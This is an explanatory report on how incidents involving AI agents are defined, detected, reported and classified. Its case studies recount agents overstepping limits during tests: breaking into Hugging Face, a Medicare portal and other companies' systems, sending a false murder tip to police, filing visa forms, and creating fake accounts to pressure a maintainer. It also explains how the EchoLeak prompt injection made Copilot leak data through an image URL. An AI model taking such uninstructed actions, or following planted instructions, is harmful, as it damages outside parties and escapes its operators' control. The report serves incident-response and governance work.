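# Incident reporting and response for AI agents

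## What agents, incidents and near misses are

Incident reporting means recording events in which a technology caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the records to people who can act on them. Aviation, healthcare and industrial plants have formal systems for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how investigators in those fields use the reports to review single accidents and to find recurring causes. The practice is still new in artificial intelligence. Public databases rely largely on published information and voluntary submissions, which seldom include the evidence an investigator would most want, such as the AI system's written reasoning or browser history. Governments have only recently begun to require reports directly from companies, just as AI agents are coming into wide use.

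### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can book a flight, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights.

Most current agents are built around a language model. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles the model's inputs, passes its outputs to tools and returns the results. A tool is anything that lets the model look something up or change something, such as a browser, a coding environment, an email account or a bank account. The agent works in a loop. It reads the task, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or someone stops it.

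Some systems contain several agents that divide a task among themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions are widely used in policy, reserves the term "agentic AI" for these systems in its explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. The distinction is useful to engineers, but single-agent and multi-agent systems raise much the same reporting problems, which are usually worse when there are more agents.

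Three features of agents cause most of those problems. The first is that harm builds up over a sequence of steps. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent with remote command-line access to a user's computer made a series of unintended changes that left it unusable. Each command in such a sequence can look harmless on its own. A report that records only that the computer will not start omits the steps that others could learn from. Ezell and colleagues therefore treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes that starts with training and design choices, continues through the task and the tools, and finishes with the agent's mistakes in reading a situation or choosing an action.

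Agents also act directly on outside systems. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually decides whether to act on it and may catch the error. An agent can make a payment, delete a file or send a message without a person checking it first. By the time somebody notices a mistake, it may already have harmed a person or company that never chose to use the agent and has no contract with anyone who built it.

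The third complication is that the record of what happened is split among several organisations. One company may have trained the model, another may have deployed the agent, and the agent may have used services run by several others. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signals of an incident are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream applications, so no single organisation can see them all.

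### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper they wrote for the OECD. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Four groups of harm count:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
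- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda define incidents broadly. They count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier has caused an incident even if nobody was hurt. They also include misuse, and harm that arises when two or more AI systems interact. They add a tier for serious incidents, such as deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and a higher tier for disasters that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. They also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, which matters for agents because they can repeat a minor error thousands of times before anyone checks.

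The same paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not, and standing conditions in which nothing has happened yet. Suppose a company's purchasing agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account. If the money is lost, that is an incident. If the bank's fraud check stops the transfer, it is a near miss. If the agent has instead paid everyone correctly so far but has unlimited authority to pay, the company has a hazard but no event to report.

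Deciding whether an event could "plausibly" have caused harm, and so counts as a near miss, means judging what would have happened had one safeguard failed. Two competent people reading the same log may disagree. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's open problems, and show that existing collections draw it in different places. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, accepts alleged "near harm" events as incidents, while the OECD's definition requires that harm occurred. Comparing totals from two such sources therefore requires first checking where each draws the boundary.

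Sidhu and colleagues find no settled way to count incidents. If one model makes the same mistake at 500 companies, there may be one incident or 500. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do little to settle this, because they define narrower terms and not "incident" itself. The AI Act attaches duties to a "serious incident" and SB 53 to a "critical safety incident".

### When the agent is the target and when it is the source

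Companies could hand agent incidents to the teams that already respond to computer break-ins, but how well that works depends on whether the AI was the target of the incident or the source of the harm. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a category for each in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a security incident, an attacker compromises the AI system or its data, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, harm follows from the AI's misuse or malfunction.

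Five months later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance with a more precise term for part of that second category. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures of the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. The definition covers measures that set the limits of the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. These limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the particular act. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking and include moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and carrying out financial transactions nobody approved.

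In US federal documents, "SI" stands for "super intelligence" but refers to AI in general, whereas researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. An executive order in September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in their non-statutory documents, and gave it the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the older name, so a company that describes the same event to both governments may have to use different terms.

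Under the agencies' definition, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. Security testers demonstrated the technique on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by hiding instructions in an email that let them extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Such an event belongs with security incidents, because an adversary instructed the agent. The definition also excludes cases where a criminal tells his own agent to break into a bank, which Raunak and Cihon would classify as misuse.

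Security incidents and control incidents are clearly defined, but investigators may be unable to tell them apart in the first hours. In the case of the purchasing agent and the missing €40,000, if a fraudster hid a payment instruction in an invoice, the company has had a security incident and should look for an intruder. If the agent skipped the approval step of its own accord, the company has had a control incident, and every other copy of that agent is suspect. The bank statement looks identical in both cases, so investigators can only tell them apart with a record of what the agent read before it paid. An incident can also be a mixture of the two, if planted text prompts an agent to act and the agent then does damage the attacker never asked for. The guidance uses the term "primary cause", which suggests that investigators will have to judge how much each cause contributed.

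One event can also be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to, its operator has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The operator and the owner may then report the same events under different rules and to different authorities, each without knowing that the other has reported them. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, adds that AI can have other roles in a cyberattack, such as making phishing more convincing.

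Control incidents also differ from OECD incidents in that they require no external harm. An agent that switches off its monitoring software during an internal test has caused a control incident, but under the OECD's definition it has produced at most a hazard. Conversely, an agent with authority to issue refunds may miscalculate hundreds of them, causing losses without breaching any limit. The meaning of "near miss" differs in the same way. The OECD uses it for an event that came close to causing harm, while the US agencies use it for one that fell short of a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one, as when an agent tries to disable its monitor and a permission check stops it.

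### The parties and what each can see

Five parties matter in most agent incidents. The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, builds the model or the agent. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations. Tool suppliers run the services that the agent calls, affected third parties suffer the consequences, and a regulator receives reports and may investigate. The table gives the usual position of each, though contracts and technical arrangements can change it.

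| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; inputs, reasoning text and outputs, if it hosts the model and keeps logs | The deployer's internal rules; the effect on outside systems |
| Deployer | The task, the permissions it gave the agent, its own approvals and losses | Training history; similar failures at other deployers |
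| Tool supplier | The requests that reached its service, and the account behind them | The reason for a request |
| Affected third party | The damage, and the logs of its own systems | Often, any sign that an agent was involved |
| Regulator | Whatever others report, and what it has legal power to demand | Events nobody reports; the volume of agent activity that went well |

A developer that tests its own agent is also the deployer and holds most of the record, so incidents inside AI companies are easier to reconstruct than those at their customers. When a separate deployer runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the developer may have no view of what happens. Responsibilities in these arrangements remain unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers,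 deployers and users as a matter still to clarify.

### The course of an incident and the uses of a report

Handling an incident well takes seven steps. First, a monitoring program, an employee or an outsider's complaint brings the incident to light. Staff then classify it, to decide how urgent it is and which rules apply, and preserve the evidence before logs expire or a restart erases them. They contain the agent by cutting off its access or shutting it down. They notify the authorities and the people affected, investigate what made the incident possible, and change the controls to make a repeat less likely. Real cases rarely follow this order. Containment often cannot wait for classification, and a legal deadline may pass long before the investigation ends. The federal guidance groups its ten practices slightly differently, under prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

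People write incident reports to comply with the law, to deal with an emergency, and to learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, draws a similar distinction in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The slides separate formal notification, which goes one way from a company to an authority within a set period; incident response, which happens in real time among internal teams and affected parties; and the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

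Each purpose calls for different facts. An authority checking compliance needs to know who ran the system, what harm followed, and when the company found out, because those facts determine whether a duty applied and whether the company met it. In an emergency, the reader is someone who can intervene, such as a tool supplier able to cancel an access key, and needs to know what the agent can still reach and whom to call. A rough message within ten minutes is more useful to that reader than an accurate one within ten days. People trying to learn from an event need to know why it happened, which controls failed and which held, and how often similar agents run without trouble, since twenty incidents in a thousand runs call for a very different response from twenty in a billion. Speed and the company's name hardly matter for this purpose.

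These needs conflict. The Frontier Model Forum warns governments against setting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, assuming that a duty to report creates any capacity to respond, and creating sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal duties. The Forum's members have an interest in the last point because they would bear those duties. But the worry is reasonable, because engineers will probably write fewer frank notes to their peers if they think those notes may become legal filings.

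In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that policymakers in different countries can compare cases. They state that the framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action, and suggest that further guidelines could collect information on causes and mitigations from those with privileged access. A regulator that adopted only this framework would get comparable accounts of what had happened, but would still have to ask the developer and the deployer what to change.

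## How incidents come to light, and how long it takes

Someone usually notices an agent's mistake, and the people affected find out about it, before the first public account appears. The delays between these events have different causes, so it helps to measure them separately. Time to detect runs from the event until someone recognises it, and depends mainly on monitoring. Time to notify runs from detection until the affected party or a government learns of it, and depends mainly on the company's decisions. Time to publish runs from detection to the first public account. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, notified the affected company on the day it recognised one 2026 incident. In another, notification took at least four weeks.

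### Who notices

Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring that large developers use. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen a model's inputs and outputs as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the first layer flagged. A third set of monitors periodically searches accumulated logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

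A person still has to decide whether each alert matters, and that person can be wrong even when the monitor has worked. On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity in the company's research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the events that followed. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into another company's systems.

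Staff can also search old logs for events that no monitor flagged. Software does most of the reading, but people decide what to look for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records after models under test had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the search found four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Such a search can find incidents that are months old if the logs still exist.

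Users and other affected people notice things that neither kind of monitoring picks up. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and deployer may have no sign of it in their own data, in which case detection depends entirely on complaints. A complaint may be a bug report, a call to the police or a newspaper story. An organisation whose system an agent has entered is better placed to detect the incident, particularly if it has its own security team, but it may be unable to tell whose agent it was.

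Outside researchers, auditors, and contractors who run tests for developers also discover incidents. The press and public incident databases usually come last, because both depend on somebody having already noticed the incident. A journalist can force a company to publish an incident it has known about for weeks, which shortens the time to publish but not the time to detect.

### How often people notice before monitors do

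*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the best figure on how many incidents come to light through each channel. People, either engineers or customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

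The researchers used Microsoft's internal incident database, which holds engineers' notes on each fault and how they fixed it. They selected incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that staff had resolved or mitigated, and that either were linked to a generative-AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. This produced hundreds of thousands of records. They drew an equal number of other cloud incidents from the same period for comparison.

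Monitors of the AI services missed more incidents and also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools built for other kinds of software. Such monitors can detect slow responses and errors, but they are less able to detect bad answers that arrive promptly, which users often had to report themselves.

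Late or vague detection caused problems later in the response. Many incidents went to the wrong team first, which Chen and colleagues attribute to people having reported them, and the AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than the others.

The 38.3% supports Sidhu and colleagues' claim that automated monitoring is insufficient, but it is weaker evidence about agents because the data come from one company and end in early 2024, before agents were in wide use. Among the severe AI incidents the researchers studied in depth, 49.8% were performance problems, 35.7% were failed deployments (faults in getting a model or service running), and only 14.5% concerned the content of the model's output. The 38.3% also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, since those never entered the database. If an agent sends a false statement through a working web form, a monitor of service health would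 record a success. For agents, people could therefore account for a larger share of detections, or a larger share of incidents could go undetected.

### Six cases from 2026

The table gives the four dates for six sets of events in 2026. It does not show whether any of them met a legal reporting threshold.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party or government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
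| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September; agency read it on 11 September | 24 September |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Test contractor; developers had notice in late July | Date not established | By 18 September |
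| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's 20 visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Date not established | Date not established | By 5 December |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model | July | Date not established | Date not established | Detailed account in October |

While trying to solve a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first and, according to the security vendor Rescana, had contained the activity by 13 July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July that attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach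 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. The alert of 19 July was about what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own network that day, and responders saw no link to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies needed both sets of records to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

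OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The alert of 27 June was followed by another on 5 July, when heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service. Responders took the service offline and applied fixes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI recognised what its agents had done at Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion and nearly eight weeks after it first saw related behaviour in May.

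By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the incident with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later released its own technical account, and METR, an independent evaluator, also reviewed the agents' behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, and Trajectory Labs published paired reports on another incident that involved them both. With two accounts, readers can compare dates and see what each party knew at the time, which a single company's account seldom allows.

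In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

OpenAI was the first to notice the Medicare breach, but only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to re-examine earlier activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence released in the Australian parliament, describes a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

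Staff there checked the inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The agency first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting. The government made the case public on 24 September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the announcement that day.

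Bot Mutiny gives 84 days from breach to notice, but it uses the date outside Australia for the breach (18 June) and the Australian date for the notice (10 September). Using Australian time for both gives 83 days. The one-day difference is harmless here, but it would matter more under a rule that gives a company 24 or 72 hours to report, so a report form should ask for times with a time zone.

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. The exercise featured a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July", so the contractor appears to have known before Google did. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after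 the *Wall Street Journal* first reported them. Google's security team had contacted the affected companies by then. Irregular said that the same problem caused similar incidents with other developers' models. One fault at a shared contractor can therefore produce incidents at several developers, each of which may report its own without mentioning the rest.

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic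 contacted them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

Anthropic's models also submitted 20 applications for US visas through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that none had been processed by the time they were discovered. The three-month gap suggests that the first application went unnoticed, or that it was noticed but did not lead to an effective fix. Detecting the first application promptly might have prevented the other 19.

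Anthropic had covered the Philadelphia case in a report published on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the behaviour into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. It withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. The anonymity is defensible, but it makes incidents harder to count, because someone with only the report cannot match an unnamed agency to a case in the press.

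In July, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Because the tester was a public authority, an arrangement in which companies report to the government would need some other way to cover this incident.

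### Where the time went

Four of the cases have dates firm enough to compare. The first row gives the dates when OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, recognised and published the incident.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to notify | Time to publish, from detection | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
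| Gemini | About 7–13 weeks | Not established | About 7–8 weeks | About 16–20 weeks |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days | 83 days |

Detection accounted for most of the delay in the Philadelphia case and more than half of it in the Medicare case. A rule requiring companies to report within a set number of days of discovering an incident would not have shortened the weeks before detection, because the reporting period starts only when somebody notices the incident. Such a rule might even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Regulators who want earlier reports therefore have to address monitoring as well as deadlines.

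The long delays partly reflect how the companies found these events. OpenAI reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident, and such a review will find old incidents. A company that never searched would have no 54-day delay to report. Undiscovered incidents have no detection time, so an average over known incidents understates how long incidents go unnoticed. A run of disclosures, like the one from July to October 2026, may mean that developers had started searching, not that their agents had become worse.

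Responsibility for the delay in notifying is easier to assign. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have handled its response better. It had planned to finish the investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, because an early notice may be wrong or may send people after a problem that does not exist. But Services Australia had a vulnerability to fix, and one paragraph and a web address would have been enough for it to start. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made contact while it was still investigating, and the answers it received helped it to finish.

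The recipients also added delays. A notice sent to a public inbox counts as sent even if nobody opens it until the next afternoon, and the Medicare correspondence shows that an agency can take over a week to pass a warning up to the officials who coordinate a national response. A staffed emergency contact at each large agency would have removed part of the delay at little cost.

Hugging Face, a technology company with staff who can reconstruct an attack, is also the only affected organisation in these accounts known to have noticed the incident by itself. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police each had some trace of the event in their systems for more than eleven weeks without recognising it. The police were hardly negligent, since a false tip from an agent looks like one from a person. The developer's logs may be the only realistic way to detect events of this kind.

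### From test environments to ordinary use

All six cases arose in testing, training or evaluation, so they are limited evidence about the agents that businesses use every day and can't be used to estimate how often those agents fail. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do, and the main model involved was a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about something that did not happen. The Next Web describes a similar set-up in the four incidents from Anthropic's log search, where the models lacked their usual cyber safeguards and Anthropic had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

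How long incidents went unnoticed may be more informative than what the agents did. Developers testing their own agents took weeks to notice, even though they hold most of the record. Detecting incidents from logs alone should be harder in commercial deployments, where privacy rules or contracts may stop developers from searching customers' records as freely as their own.

Deployed agents usually have someone waiting for the result who can notice when something goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent left a user's computer unusable, which the owner would almost certainly have noticed. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote publicly that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin was the user, the injured party and the first to publish, so the news was out within days and no company had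 to decide whether to notify him.

Each of those agents damaged something that belonged to its user. When the harm falls on an outsider, the user may see a completed task and have no reason to complain. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip, the customer might have seen only that the form had gone through. The police would have had a message in a spam folder, and the developer would have had one transcript among hundreds of millions. The cases that become public from ordinary use will therefore tend to involve visible damage to users, while those from testing will tend to reflect what developers choose to search for and disclose. Combining them would not give a fair sample of either.

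## Classifying an incident and choosing what a report asks

After someone notices an incident, staff have to classify it. They usually use an incident taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for describing an incident's cause, course, harm or severity.

### What the categories are for

Categories help staff send an event to the right team. An agent's mistaken payment could be work for the finance department, for security staff looking for an intruder, or for the engineers who maintain the agent. Chen and colleagues found that many AI incidents at Microsoft went to the wrong team first. Categories also let a lawyer check whether an event meets a reporting threshold, the condition under which the company must report it. Finally, they let an authority count many events together. Five hundred written accounts of agent failures are hard to use as evidence of a common weakness until someone groups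 similar ones.

Most existing schemes serve one of these purposes better than the others, as classifying the same event under each scheme shows. EchoLeak, the prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test because its mechanism is public and it falls near several category boundaries.

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business prose. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and the instructions lead it to put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking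 anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. It had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against a customer.

### Schemes that classify causes

Ezell and colleagues classify the causes of agent incidents in the most detail. They divide the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the data, feedback and learning methods that developers used to train the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. A fault in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for instance, a change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

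Contextual factors are specific to a deployment. The task may be vague, or come with conflicting instructions or too small a budget. A tool may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job needs. The information the agent relies on may be missing or false, or an attacker may have planted it.

Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes, and come closest in time to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add card payments to a website:

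- Observation: the assistant overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it fails to realise that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly.
- Decision-making: it writes its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one is available.
- Action execution: it picks a sound plan but leaves out the code for handling errors.

These labels describe observable behaviour. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

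They also classify EchoLeak. The system factor is scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor is a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. They cannot tell which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the planted commands from the user's request, or it may have recognised the difference and complied anyway.

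Each label suggests a different repair. Microsoft's engineers can improve the filters, and a customer can keep outside email away from Copilot, an option that Microsoft's patches reportedly added. The cognitive label matters most to the model's developer. If the model cannot distinguish the sources of the text it processes, marking each source more clearly might help. If it can distinguish them and still follows the wrong instructions, the developer probably has to change how the model ranks instructions.

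Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence outsiders would need: logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs; the model's reasoning text; and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch. Even the reasoning text might not settle the question, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

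The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is one of two other causal schemes that cover AI systems in general. It records what a system was for, which techniques it used and what technical fault caused the failure. Coders mark each label "known" or "potential". *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) reports on the first 41 incidents. The coders were machine-learning and AI safety specialists at PhD level, but they marked 51% of the labels "potential" because public sources did not let them establish more.

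The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is much coarser. Sidhu and colleagues summarise its three variables as the entity that caused the event, whether the act was intentional, and its timing. EchoLeak clearly happened after deployment, but the other two values depend on the coder's viewpoint. A coder who treats the attacker as the cause would choose "human" and "intentional", while one who treats Copilot as the cause would choose "AI" and "unintentional". The scheme is useful for separating attacks from malfunctions in a large collection if the coders agree on a viewpoint beforehand, but an engineer could not use it to work out what to repair.

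### Schemes that classify agent failure modes

A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, whether or not it has yet. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes for agents in April 2025. The team drew on its own tests, reviews by other groups at Microsoft and interviews with outside practitioners. It divided the failures into security failures, which compromise the agent's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separated failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

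Fourteen months later the team revised it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) adds seven categories:

- supply-chain compromise, in which a third party's plugin or tool description carries harmful instructions;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal without fully compromising the agent;
- trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions and another agent believes it;
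- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example with text too small for a person to read;
- session contamination, in which material introduced early in a long task biases later steps;
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of the agent's own tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan.

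Several of these respond to changes in the technology. Screen-operating agents had moved from research into commercial use, and 99 catalogued vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol software appeared in 2025. Others came from twelve months of red-team attacks on deployed agents, which confirmed some of the original predictions and contradicted others. The 2025 version already included the weakness that testers exploited most consistently, getting around human approval.

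In the 2025 taxonomy, EchoLeak is a cross-domain prompt injection, a kind of security failure that predates agents. Someone classifying it with the 2026 version could reasonably add goal hijacking. Either category helps people decide what to test next, including in other companies' products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) pairs EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research. In both cases, a crafted email could make an assistant with inbox access send private data to an attacker. A scheme based on product names or harms could easily have obscured the fact that two vendors had the same weakness within months of each other.

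Classifying an incident by failure mode requires less private information than classifying it by cause, because security researchers usually publish how an attack works. But a published attack doesn't show how many other products share the flaw. Microsoft intends its failure-mode taxonomy for anticipating threats and warns against using it as a compliance checklist.

### Schemes that classify harm

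The framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) starts with an incident's consequences. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts both into types such as financial loss and violations of human rights. The MIT repository's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

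The MIT scheme classifies EchoLeak under privacy and security. With CSET's framework, a coder has to decide whether the exploit affected anyone, and people who know the case well describe it differently. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product on sale. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records it as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

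Kumar and colleagues' distinction matters a great deal for counting. Their registry holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Realised harm occurred in five of the 285 that came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and in 179 of the 202 that were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. The overall share of records involving realised harm, 38%, therefore mainly reflects how many of each kind the registry contains. It would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents had become no safer.

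Whether a law applies can depend on the same distinction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depends on harm, not compromise, so a vulnerability like EchoLeak falls outside it unless harm follows. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines an AI security incident as one that leads to harm, so it would class EchoLeak as a vulnerability with no incident. Its scheme records vulnerabilities separately and links them to any incidents, since one vulnerability can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

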